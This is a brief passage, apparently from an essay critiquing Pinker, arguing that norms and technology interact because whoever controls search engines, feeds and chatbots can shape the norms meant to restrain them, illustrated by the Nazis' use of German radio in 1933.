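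Pinker also treats norms and technology as separate causes, although his own account of norms connects them. He says the biggest threats to freedom lie in whether information can "feed back (or not)" on collective decisions. That information now travels largely through search engines, feeds and chatbots, so whoever controls these can affect the norms meant to restrain them. Norms and technology combined in Germany in 1933, when a change of government turned the radio stations into a source of votes for the Nazis.
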